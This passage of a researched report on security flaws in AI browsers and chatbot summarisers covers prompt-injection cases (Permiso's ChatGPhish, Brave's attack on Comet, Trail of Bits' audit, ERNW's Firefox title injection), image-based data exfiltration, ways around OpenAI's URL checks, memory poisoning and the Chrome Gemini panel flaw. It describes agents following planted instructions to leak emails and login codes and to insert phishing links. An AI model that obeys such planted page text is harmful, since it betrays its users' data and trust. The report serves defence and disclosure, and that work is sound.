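### A harmless summary with false answers behind it

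Trail of Bits made AI browsers claim that Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, was the first man on the Moon. In the same tests, the researchers got a recommendation for a fictitious company that supposedly made AI training 100 times cheaper. They planted the false material in a PDF and in a gist, a short text file that anyone can publish on GitHub.

A model would normally reject the claim about Gagarin. To get around this, the researchers invented a corporate security policy that required the model to rely on facts in the document before looking elsewhere. They also hid the claim by telling the model to answer any request for a summary with one sentence about butterflies. A user who asked for a summary would see nothing about the Moon, and the false claim would appear only when the user asked a related question in the same chat.

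The products were full agents, but this attack used none of their tools, so it could also work against a text-only summariser that accepts follow-up questions. If a summariser writes one summary and then discards the conversation, the attacker can corrupt only that summary. Trail of Bits does not report how often the attack succeeded.

The summary also left out everything in the document and gave only the sentence about butterflies. An omission like this is harder to notice than a false claim, because the reader can't tell from the summary what to check.

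A false summary can also persuade the user to take actions that the model cannot. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on the open-source browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article shaped the summary, which led the user to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers fixed the problem in version 0.32.0.

### Permiso's test with Firefox and ChatGPT

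*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, shows what can happen when an assistant displays more than plain text. The researchers added instructions to a README, the introductory page of a GitHub project. They opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarise it.

ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project. Below it, in the same format, ChatGPT added an alert about a new device on the user's account, with a clickable link to the researchers' site. Nothing in the answer showed that the alert came from the README.

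In a second version, ChatGPT displayed a QR code from the researchers' own storage. A QR code moves the attack to the user's phone, beyond the desktop browser's defences. The user cannot hover over the code to see its address, and a password manager on the computer cannot detect the wrong site. A third version loaded an image through a link-shortening service and recorded the resulting request. The researchers repeated the link and QR-code attacks on an ordinary web page about Kosovo, which showed that the problem was not specific to GitHub.

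Permiso had previously used injected text to corrupt Microsoft Copilot's email summaries. An email has to pass spam filters and other checks before it reaches the user, but a user only has to visit a web page to be exposed to an injection.

Permiso published screenshots but no success rate, so its findings show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Whether the attack works also depends on where the instructions appear on the page. Firefox's 2025 code sent ChatGPT only about the first 7,400 characters of a page, so it would have cut off instructions at the end of a long article.

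### How an image sends data out

Loading an image requires a web request, and an assistant that displays images can make that request without a click:

1. The page tells the model to include an image from a certain address.
2. The model writes the image's address in Markdown, which is still only text.
3. The assistant's display code turns the Markdown into an image element.
4. The browser automatically requests the image from that address.
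5. The server at that address records the request.

A link works the same way, except that the browser normally waits for the user to click it. However, *Trust No AI* (2024) points out that Slack, Discord and Teams automatically fetch links to display a preview. A user who pasted a corrupted summary into one of them could trigger the request without clicking anything.

The amount of information that leaks depends on whether the image address is fixed or the model builds a new one:

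| Information | What the attacker needs | Did Permiso show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's network address and browser type, and the time of the answer | Any image that loads automatically | Yes |
| The page that requested the image | The same, if the browser sends this detail | Yes, where supported |
| That a particular person summarised the page | Enough of the details above to identify the person | No, but Permiso says the combined data could confirm it |
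| Private text from the page, chat or memory | An image address that contains the text | No |

The details Permiso collected tell the attacker little new if the attacker runs the page, because an ordinary visit already discloses the user's network address and browser type. The image adds only that the user asked ChatGPT about the page, and when. On a site that someone else runs, such as GitHub, the attacker would not normally see any of this.

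Leaking private text would be much more serious. If the model copied a line from the user's inbox into the image address, the attacker would find it in the server's log, even if the image was invisible. Permiso did not demonstrate this, but other researchers have. *Trust No AI* lists 11 affected products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

### How OpenAI restricts image addresses

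Microsoft closed this channel in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a Content Security Policy that generally stopped images from loading, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Rehberger, the security researcher who writes that blog, had reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI responded in December 2023 with a narrower fix. Willison (2023) explained in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that ChatGPT still allowed outside images but first checked whether each was "safe". Rehberger found ways around the check, and OpenAI's iPhone and Mac apps initially lacked it. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025.

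OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the newer rule, under which ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already found exactly that address. The crawler records public web addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations. An address containing a line from a private email would not be in the crawler's records, so ChatGPT would either try another site or warn the user. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because many legitimate sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere.

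The rule leaves a small gap because an attacker could publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the crawler to index them. An injected instruction could then make the model spell out a secret by loading the pages one at a time. Browsers complicate this by storing pages they have already loaded and sometimes sending requests out of order. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send.

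Permiso's images loaded despite this rule, possibly because of how Firefox delivers a page. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for that chat, and Firefox puts the page's text into that message. ChatGPT may therefore have treated the attacker's image address as one the user had typed. A user on OpenAI's forum describes a similar pattern in *Did something change?*, where an image failed the check when an outside tool supplied its address but loaded when the user pasted the same address into the chat.

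Neither Permiso nor OpenAI has confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the check should still block an address that the model builds from private text, because that address would not appear in the user's message. But a hostile page could supply all 36 addresses, so the crawler would not need to find them. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### OpenAI's handling of the report

Permiso reported its findings to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. The next day, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent a revised report with screenshots and fuller instructions on 1 May. OpenAI first classified this as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier report. On 7 May, Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact further, and it published three weeks later.

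The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, but doesn't show whether it planned a change. The original report may also have overstated the flaw. Its title listed cross-site scripting as a consequence, but the revised title mentioned only data leakage and phishing, and none of the published tests ran a script.

eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) reported on 31 May that there was apparently no fix. Mascellino asked OpenAI for comment, but his June article, *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page*, includes no reply. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a specific fix as of early December 2026.

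The closest thing is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI already offered to enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the setting began reaching personal accounts on 4 June, six days after Permiso published. OpenAI does not present it as a response to Permiso.

With the setting on, ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* as of December. That could stop both the QR code and the tracking image. The page doesn't list clickable links among the restrictions, and OpenAI warns that injected instructions can still make an answer wrong. The setting also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged.

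### False information that outlasts the chat

An assistant that remembers earlier chats can retain a false statement as well as an injected instruction. A filter is less likely to catch the false statement because it does not have to look like an instruction.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner illustrate this with the test in which Comet listed the animals Alice liked. Comet, Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas all drew on earlier chats, so any of them might have added monkeys to the list if the researchers had also summarised a hostile page on another site that falsely said she liked monkeys.

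The researchers' more serious example is a fake bank website with a false phone number. The assistant might recognise the site as fraudulent when the user visits it. But if the user later asks for the bank's number, the assistant may find the false one in its history without the details that made the site suspicious. The researchers did not carry out this attack, but they did see ChatGPT Atlas confuse information from different tabs, which makes such a mistake plausible.

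Injected instructions can also tell an assistant to save information. Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* quotes an account of Rehberger's earlier experiments, in which he used outside content to plant memories that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat. ChatGPT used these memories in later conversations.

Companies have begun to use a similar technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

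The prompts were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens a chatbot's website with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Website owners can easily add these buttons with free tools.

Firefox's sidebar delivers its own prompts to most chatbots in much the same way, but the browser writes the request and includes the page as material to summarise. The marketing buttons send a request written entirely by the website, which the chatbot receives as though the user had typed it. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in web pages might follow such a request.

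Microsoft counted attempts to alter assistants' memories but not how many succeeded. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief choosing a supplier because of a planted recommendation, are hypothetical.

Microsoft also points out that others could exploit a planted preference, because an assistant that has learned to treat a site as trustworthy may give extra weight to everything on it, including comments by strangers.

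### Mozilla's "pranking" argument

The Mozilla bug tracker entry *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?* gives a less worried view. In it, freddy investigated Firefox's prompts after a Mastodon user complained that the browser inserted page text without proper escaping. Simple injections that had once worked on Orbit, an earlier Firefox extension, did not work on Firefox's summaries. Fake closing tags let text escape the sections marked as the page's title and content, but the model still tried to summarise that text. Firefox also passed on special markers that some models use to identify system messages.

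One commenter expected little harm because Firefox's prompt was so short, and called the problem mostly "a vandalization/pranking issue". The discussion at that point covered two features with very different risks.

Firefox's link previews use a model on the user's device to pick out a page's key points, which Firefox displays as plain text. The argument that corrupting a summary is only a prank works fairly well here. The preview isn't connected to a chatbot account, and plain text cannot load an image. A site's owner who wanted to mislead readers could also put the false claim on the page itself.

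The text of a local summary can still do harm. A stranger's comment could corrupt the summary of an honest site, or a site owner could use hidden text to falsify the summary of a page that is accurate for human readers. Running the model locally does not prevent this. The Hacker News reports that researchers got past the filters on Apple's on-device model by combining an injection attack with a Unicode character that reverses text direction, and could then control the model's output. Apple fixed the problem in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Apple's model also writes Firefox's summaries on recent iPhones, but the report does not mention any attempt to carry out the attack through Firefox.

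The complaint was about the other feature, the chatbot sidebar. Firefox's prompt is minimal, but the chatbot that receives it may have access to the web, saved memory and the user's account. Another commenter reported using page text to make chatbots tell jokes, visit outside sites and save data to the user's memory. The commenter thought an attacker might also be able to read the memory and send it out, but did not claim to have done this. Together with Permiso's phishing links, these results show that the pranking argument does not hold for the sidebar.

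Mozilla closed the bug with a change in Firefox 148 that removes fake tags and cleans up prompts. For example, the change prevents text in a page title from being mistaken for the end of the title section. It would not have stopped Permiso's attack, which used ordinary sentences instead of fake tags.

A participant in the discussion also recommended running summaries in a logged-out session, so that an injected instruction could not reach the user's account or saved memory. The developer of the change replied that the patch now did this. However, the final description mentions only the tags and prompts, so it is unclear whether the released version used a logged-out session.

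### Safer ways to display a summary

Permiso says its findings are not a Firefox bug. That is right about the display, because the sidebar shows the chatbot's own website and the chatbot's operator decides whether links and images work. In a built-in assistant, the browser's maker can decide this itself.

In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Andi Ahmeti of Permiso describes the issue as more a problem of trust boundaries than of the model. This is true of the images and live links, which better display code could have blocked even after the model followed the page's instructions, but less true of the fake alert, because its text would still have appeared in the summary.

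| Defence | False statements and omissions | Phishing links | Remote images, including QR codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Remain | The user can't click them but can copy the address | Do not load |
| Blocking remote images | Remain | Remain | Do not load |
| Automatically loading only addresses known to be public | Remain | A warning may appear before the link opens | Known public images still load |
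| A label naming the source | Remain, with their source shown | Remain, with their source shown | Remain, with their source shown |

Plain text is the simplest output format for a summariser. The limited formatting that keeps a summary from running as code is also safe here, as long as the display code does not turn anything in the model's answer into a link or an image.

If a summary needs links, the browser can display the full address of each one and ask the user before opening it. Allowing only links that already appear on the page would not help much, since Permiso's malicious link was on the page. A rule that limited links to the same site would have blocked it, but would also block many legitimate references.

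A warning that appears only for an unknown address is likely to work better than one on every link. OpenAI says that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which users did not reliably notice or act on security warnings.

The browser should add the source label, because if the model writes it, an attacker can control it through injected instructions. Permiso's injected instructions dictated the answer's headings, including the one above the genuine summary. The label also has to cover the whole answer, because the browser cannot identify which sentences the page influenced. Real account alerts should appear in a separate part of the window where the model cannot write.

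None of these measures removes a false statement from memory. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, and to check where a "Summarize with AI" button leads before clicking it. These checks can catch a planted recommendation, but they're less useful against a wrong phone number in an old chat, which the user may have no reason to look for. A summariser can avoid the problem by saving nothing from the pages it reads.

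## When a summariser shares a session with stronger tools

In many products, the model that writes the summary also has tools for opening pages, reading accounts and filling in forms. It uses them in the user's own session, the one already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. A request for a summary can then end with a stranger holding the user's private data, if four conditions hold at once:

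- text on the page can influence the model
- the model can reach private data
- the model has an outward channel
- neither a check outside the model nor an alert user stops the transfer in time

The first three conditions are the ingredients of data theft from the earlier comparison of summarising and acting. The fourth explains why a theft that is possible in principle may still fail. An outside check is ordinary program code that blocks an action, or asks the user about it, regardless of what the model concludes. A model's own refusal does not count, because recognising an attack removes the first condition only until a better-worded attack, which may restore it.

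An attacker who wants to change something rather than steal data only needs the model to have a tool that can make the change. The model doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out.

### A login code posted on Reddit

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment on the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet's assistant read the comment and, with no further input from the user, did the following:

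1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The second step worked even though the user was already logged in to Perplexity, because the instructions used a slightly altered version of its web address, which counts as a different domain.

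The same-origin policy did not help. It stops a Reddit page from reading Gmail, but here the assistant read Gmail with the user's own access and then posted the code in a reply on Reddit. A rule against contacting unfamiliar sites would not have blocked that reply, because the user had chosen to visit Reddit.

Chaikin and Sahib blame Comet for passing part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They recommend separating the two, but add that the model's output is still potentially unsafe even then. They also ask whether a browser needs to be able to open email and send messages when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion.

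Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and introduced a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing showed that Perplexity had still not fully prevented this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

*Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, published by PPC Land, quotes a different account from Perplexity's head of communications, who said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair. Both accounts could be accurate if Perplexity blocked the attack Brave first demonstrated but not its variants. Brave competes with Perplexity and published no success rate, but Perplexity does not seem to dispute that the attack worked.

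### The audit before Comet's launch

Perplexity already knew about this type of attack. Before launching Comet, it had hired Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI features. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, includes a video of a successful attack from April 2025, three months before Brave's report.

The auditors began by tracing how Comet's tools moved data between the user's computer, which held the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat. The assistant could fetch web addresses, control the browser and search the user's history. They then looked for ways to make a web page direct those tools, and found four:

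| Technique | How the page presented its instructions |
|---|---|
| Summarisation instructions | As steps needed to produce the summary |
| Fake security mechanism | As a safety check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) |
| Fake system instructions | As a message from the assistant's operator |
| Fake user request | As a message from the user |

The auditors built five attacks from these techniques. Each began when the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page and ended with emails from the user's Gmail account on the attacker's server.

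Most of the attacks reached Gmail through a redirect. The page contained instructions to open another address on the attacker's site, which forwarded the browser to the user's inbox. The assistant then treated the inbox as the material the page had described. Checking the address beforehand would not have revealed the redirect, because the address was on the attacker's site and forwarded the browser only when opened.

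The first technique is particularly well suited to attacking summarisers. One attack presented the page as an article in several pieces, which the assistant had to fetch and combine before summarising them. The request was plausible because real websites do split articles across pages, but one of the pieces was the user's inbox. The assistant sent the combined text to the attacker's site as part of a web address.

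Another attack used a fake new policy requiring a validator to check all pages before summarising. The assistant submitted the user's emails to the supposed validator, which kept them and replied that the content was safe, with "98% confidence". A third attack used two pages. The first contained a forged message from the user, apologising for choosing the wrong page and authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page used that permission.

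A model's own defences can be unpredictable. One attack succeeded with a fake warning that contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the mistakes, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits doesn't explain why, and gives no success rates for any of the attacks.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. That may be true of the five attacks, but Comet's assistant could still open the user's inbox while summarising something else. In July, Brave's attack again started with a summary request and reached Gmail. Its instructions were in a stranger's comment on a well-known site, whereas the auditors had controlled the whole page.

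### A page title that Firefox passed on as the user's words

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Firefox's chatbot sidebar cannot click, type into a page or open the user's other tabs. Their tests covered what the browser lets the chatbot do, but not what the chatbot can do through the user's account with its provider, which the user may have connected to their email or calendar.

In October 2025, the security company ERNW found that a web page could reach those connections through Firefox. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, published on ERNW's blog Insinuator on 16 June 2026, demonstrates the attack with Microsoft's Copilot in the sidebar.

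The researchers put their instructions in the title of a page about ducks. Firefox sent the chatbot only part of a page's text, so an attacker could not be sure a particular sentence would be included, but at the time it sent the whole title. The title opened with a long, harmless description, so the browser tab had no room to show the instructions. The sidebar showed only the end of the prompt unless the user scrolled up. A false closing tag made the instructions seem to come after the title, as part of the user's request.

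When the user asked for a summary, Copilot found a recent login code in the user's email and requested a web address with the code in it. The researchers' server received the request, and the code matched the one in the inbox.

The free version of Copilot could retrieve only an email's subject, sender and time, not the message itself. Even this limited access was enough to expose login codes, because some websites put them in the subject line.

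Insinuator attributes the failure to a broken assumption about trust. A chatbot's operator expects that emails and web pages may contain hostile instructions, and checks them extensively. The operator is likely to assume that the user's message is intentional, and to let users do unwise things such as send their data to an outside address. But Firefox put text from a web page into that message. The same assumption may explain why ChatGPT loaded the images in Permiso's test, if Rehberger is right that it trusts any address in the user's message.

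ERNW reported the flaw to Mozilla on 20 October 2025, and Mozilla acknowledged it the next day. Mozilla discussed the problem with Microsoft, and ERNW offered to delay publication. By April 2026 Mozilla had limited the title's length, though it did not mention this in its discussion with ERNW.

A short title leaves little room for instructions, and Insinuator considers a successful attack very unlikely with the limit in place. But the title and the page's text, which can be thousands of characters long, still go into a message that the chatbot attributes to the user. ERNW preferred to attack through the title because it was more reliable, but Permiso's phishing test succeeded with ordinary sentences in the page's text. Neither the title limit nor the removal of fake tags in Firefox 148 would stop such an attack.

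ERNW could not repeat its attack in June 2026 because a bug had stopped Firefox's summaries from working with Copilot. Probably few people were exposed, because users had to choose Copilot, which Firefox's 2025 code did not list by default, and connect it to an email account. But according to Insinuator, any application that pastes outside text into a message sent in the user's name has the same weakness.

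A related flaw appears in browser extensions. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 conference paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source AI browsers and seven Chrome extensions. It classed four of the nine as tab summarisers, including Sider, an extension with 6 million users. All nine had a privileged background process that accepted prompts without checking that they came from the user. An attacker who had taken over the process that displays a web page could therefore forge a prompt. The researchers used this to retrieve a victim's unpublished paper from a conference website and to send phishing emails in the victim's name.

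That attack is harder than ERNW's because the attacker must first exploit a memory bug in the browser. But by the researchers' count, from 2023 to 2025 Chrome averaged at least one publicly recorded bug every two months that let an attacker run code in the process displaying a page. Trail of Bits adds that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes.

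### Text from another origin in ChatGPT Atlas

Comet and Copilot leaked email. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that an AI browser can also leak data from one part of a page to another, which the same-origin policy is meant to prevent.

They tested ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, with the setting that gives the agent access to the user's logged-in accounts. Their page contained a frame from another origin and a form that submitted itself once filled in. It also contained instructions to include the frame's text in any summary and enter the summary into the form. When the user requested a summary, Atlas summarised both the page and the frame, then typed the result into the form. The form sent the summary to the page's owner, who had no right to read the frame.

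The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking text from the page around it. This is more worrying because websites routinely give such frames to advertisers, so an advertisement beside an inbox could collect a summary of the emails.

Gemini in Chrome with Auto Browse, Claude for Chrome, and Comet also had the abilities this attack requires. The researchers did not find instructions that worked on these products, but they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones.

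OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the researchers wrote their paper, but it later declined the report too, according to their employer, the University of Washington.

OpenAI's objection has some merit. The researchers used a simplified injection on a page they had built, and did not measure how often a realistic attack would get past Atlas's defences. But their report examined what an attacker gains once those defences fail, and a simplified injection is enough to show that.

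*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied much of the missing evidence in June. In its tests, the user first had the agent do a task on a page containing private data, such as an airline account. The user then moved to a different site, such as a Reddit thread, and asked for something ordinary, such as a comment on the post. There, an attacker had planted text to request the private data from the first page. A test counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly that data into the second page.

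The researchers tried 50 combinations of websites three times each, making 150 runs for each browser and model. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Browser and model | Runs with a leak, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 99 |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 |

Atlas leaked private data most often into imitations of Google Forms, in 29 of 30 runs. The attacker owned these pages and could make the request for the data look like part of the form.

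The researchers wrote the attacks for these two browsers by hand. They could automate their tests of BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and use a language model to improve the attacks. With GPT-5.4, the share of runs in which BrowserOS copied data from an insurance site to Reddit rose from 7% to 53%.

These figures don't show how often a request for a summary would lead to a leak. The user had asked the agent to write something on the attacker's page, so the agent was already typing there, and the websites were mostly imitations. But the figures partly answer OpenAI's objection, because realistic text on a page deceived Atlas in about two-thirds of attempts.

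Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. They put a page from one site inside a frame on another, then asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. With all three models, BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the outer page every time. The user had authorised a summary, but may not have realised that it would include another site's data or that the outer site could read it. There were no such leaks when the two pages were separate and neither contained an attack.

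### Other people's accounts and messages

Trail of Bits' study of several unnamed AI browsers includes attacks that begin with a summary request but affect other parts of the session.

One example is the silent login to an attacker's account, described earlier. It used a link that logs in anyone who opens it, the kind some services email to customers instead of asking for a password. The model needed only a tool that could open an address and save the resulting cookies in the user's browser.

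A second attack leaked data from one site to another. Instructions in a text file on GitHub led the agent to open a different service, where the user was logged in, and read the name on the welcome page. The agent then put the name into a web address and opened it. This worked because the browsers automatically attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests.

Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, but it is worse in one respect, because an agent can read the reply to a request and pass it on, which a site that forges a request cannot do.

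For some attacks, the attacker only needs to send a message. The researchers sent a user an Instagram direct message containing instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the latest message or their Instagram page, the agent collected the names of contacts or parts of other messages. It could send these out in a web request or, if it had a tool for using the page, in the Instagram chat. The instructions and the private data were on the same site, so even a browser that kept every origin separate would have let the agent read both. The same risk exists on any site that shows one user's writing to another, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

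The researchers could also fill the user's browsing history with pages the user never chose to visit, possibly including illegal content. This gives the attacker no information, but it leaves the user with a false record to explain.

### The button and the tools

In some of Trail of Bits' attacks, the page contained text instructing the model to treat "summarise" as shorthand for carrying out the page's instructions, so the user's request for a summary triggered the attack.

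This was possible because a "summarise" button limits only what the user asks for. It fills in a request on the user's behalf, but it doesn't disconnect the tools that come with the session. If the page's text takes control of the model, the request no longer matters, and the attacker can use whatever the model can use. The tools therefore set the limit on the possible harm:

| Attack | Private data within reach | Outward channel |
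|---|---|---|
| Comet, Brave's test | Perplexity account page and Gmail | A public reply on Reddit |
| Comet, Trail of Bits' audit | Gmail | A request to the attacker's site |
| Copilot in Firefox's sidebar | Email subjects, senders and times | A web address that Copilot fetched |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Text from another origin on the same page | A form that submitted itself |
| Unnamed browsers, cross-site leak | Sites where the user was logged in | A web address that the agent opened |
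| Unnamed browsers, login link | None needed | None needed |

The model behind Firefox's link previews has no tools. If the Reddit comment from Brave's test had deceived it, the user would have seen a strange preview, but no code would have left the browser.

The table's third row is the easiest to overlook. Both the private data and the outward channel came from Copilot and the user's account with it, not from Firefox. Anyone assessing a summariser therefore has to consider the chatbot's tools as well as the browser's. The chatbot's tools can change without any change to the browser, for instance when a user connects a calendar or the provider adds a feature.

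Users are unlikely to supply the missing check. Someone who clicks "summarise" expects only text, so they have less reason to watch what the assistant does than someone who asks it to act, for example by booking a flight. The attacks also hid evidence, using a spoiler tag on Reddit and an overlong title in Firefox. In October 2025 Brave warned, in a passage quoted by Willison, that for people logged in to sensitive accounts, "simply summarizing a Reddit post" could let an attacker steal money or private data.

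### The products in late 2026

ChatGPT Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after launch. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, presents this as more a change of strategy than a retreat. OpenAI moved the browser agent into ChatGPT's desktop app, which can use several tabs and log in to accounts, and also offers a ChatGPT extension or sidebar for Chrome.

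Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results therefore describe a discontinued browser. They are not evidence that the newer products have the same flaw, but the move to them does not by itself remove it. An agent that can use several tabs and the user's accounts may still be able to read private data and send it out. In its announcement, OpenAI does not mention any new separation between origins.

Comet was still vulnerable to new attacks almost a year after Brave's first report. In June 2026 the security company LayerX described "BioShocking", an attack in which a page persuades an AI browser that it is playing a game with its own rules. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Atlas and Comet among the products deceived. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested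 leaked data, and that most vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 2026) also covers Comet, along with four other products. It describes attacks that start from a malicious browser extension instead of a web page.

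## When other code takes over the assistant panel

If a software flaw lets a malicious extension run code inside the assistant panel, that code can use the panel's powers directly. The extension doesn't have to deceive the model, so the model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent the attack.

Forever Security, a company quoted by The Hacker News, describes a browser assistant as having a "body" in the browser, which can see the screen, open files and take actions, and a "brain" on the company's servers. The body accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com in Chrome or perplexity.ai in Comet, so anyone who can run a script in that page can also send it commands.

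*Piloting Edge Copilot*, by Kokatsu, a former member of Microsoft Edge's security team, describes an earlier example. Copilot's visible interface was a page from a Bing server, displayed inside one of Edge's own internal pages. The internal page had access to the camera and microphone by default, and to browser functions such as bookmarks. The two pages communicated through messages.

### Gemini's panel in Chrome

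The best-documented case is a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel, listed as CVE-2026-0628 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Unit 42 found that an extension with a common permission could run its own code in the panel.

Browsers give extensions more privileges than web pages but fewer than the browser itself. An extension may change a page with the user's permission, but it should not be able to control another extension or any part of the browser. The flaw let an extension use a power meant for changing pages to control the assistant panel.

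That power was declarativeNetRequest, a Chrome interface that lets extensions intercept and change web requests and responses. Ad blockers use it to stop a page from loading advertisements. An extension that can change what a page loads can also make the page load a script. The attack worked as follows:

1. The user installed the malicious extension.
2. The user clicked the Gemini button, and Chrome loaded the Gemini web app in the panel.
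3. The extension altered the app's web traffic so that the attacker's JavaScript ran inside the app.
4. Chrome gave that JavaScript the same access as Google's own code.

Opening Gemini was the only thing the user had to do after installing the extension. Unit 42 showed Google that the injected code could then:

- turn on the camera and microphone without asking
- read files and folders on the computer
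- take screenshots of any tab showing a site that used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most sites now use
- display a phishing page in the panel

The phishing page needed only the panel's position inside the browser, not any of its special access. A password request there would look more convincing than one on an unfamiliar website.

Chrome deliberately allows extensions to make the same change when Gemini is open in an ordinary tab. A script in the page could then read the user's conversation with Gemini, but users accept that sort of risk when they let an extension alter websites, and the script gains no access to the computer's files or camera. In the panel, the script gained powers the user had never given the extension.

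NVD's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to "insufficient policy enforcement in WebView tag". A WebView displays a website inside another program's interface, in this case Chrome's. GCVE's record (2026), in another vulnerability database, classes the error as missing authorisation, meaning that the software did not check whether the extension was allowed to do what it did.

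### From report to publication

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix on 5 January 2026 in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192. A one-sentence description appeared in the public catalogue the next day. The full details came out on 2 March, eight weeks after the fix, according to the OECD's *Google Chrome Gemini AI Vulnerability Exposes Users to Surveillance and Data Theft* (2026).

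The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10. On 8 January, it rated the technical impact as "total" but recorded exploitation as "none" and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. Unit 42's report describes a demonstration and names no victims. Unit 42's parent company sells a browser that it promotes as protection against such attacks, but Google reproduced the flaw, which is good evidence that it was real.

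### Why asking only for a summary did not help

Someone who opened the panel only to summarise a recipe was as exposed as someone who wanted Gemini to use the camera. Chrome gave the panel these powers when it loaded the app, regardless of what the user later asked. Even if Google's app requested only the page's visible text, an attacker's code running inside the app could also request a screenshot.

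Firefox's chatbot sidebar has no such powers, so an extension that injected code there would not gain access to the computer's files or camera. It could probably still misuse the user's chatbot account, including any email connected to it.

A browser could limit the damage possible under Chrome's design by giving summaries a separate panel that can receive only the current page's text. An extension might still find a way to run code in that panel, but the code would gain only text that many extensions can already read. The browser's own code could keep control of powers such as camera access and turn them on only after the user agreed in a window that the panel could not alter.

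Adding powers to an existing panel makes any flaw in it more serious. Google fixed CVE-2026-0628 about three weeks before it released Auto Browse, which let Gemini type into web pages. If the flaw had still been there, injected code might have been able to operate websites as well as take screenshots of them.

### The same method in other products

Gal Weizman, who publicly detailed the Chrome flaw in March, later applied the method to other products while at Forever Security. The company published the results in September 2026 under the name BragJack. The attacks needed an extension with permission to change web pages and to use declarativeNetRequest, both of which ad blockers commonly have.

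The Hacker News lists what the researchers could do in each product, including the original Chrome attack:

| Power gained | Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude for Chrome |
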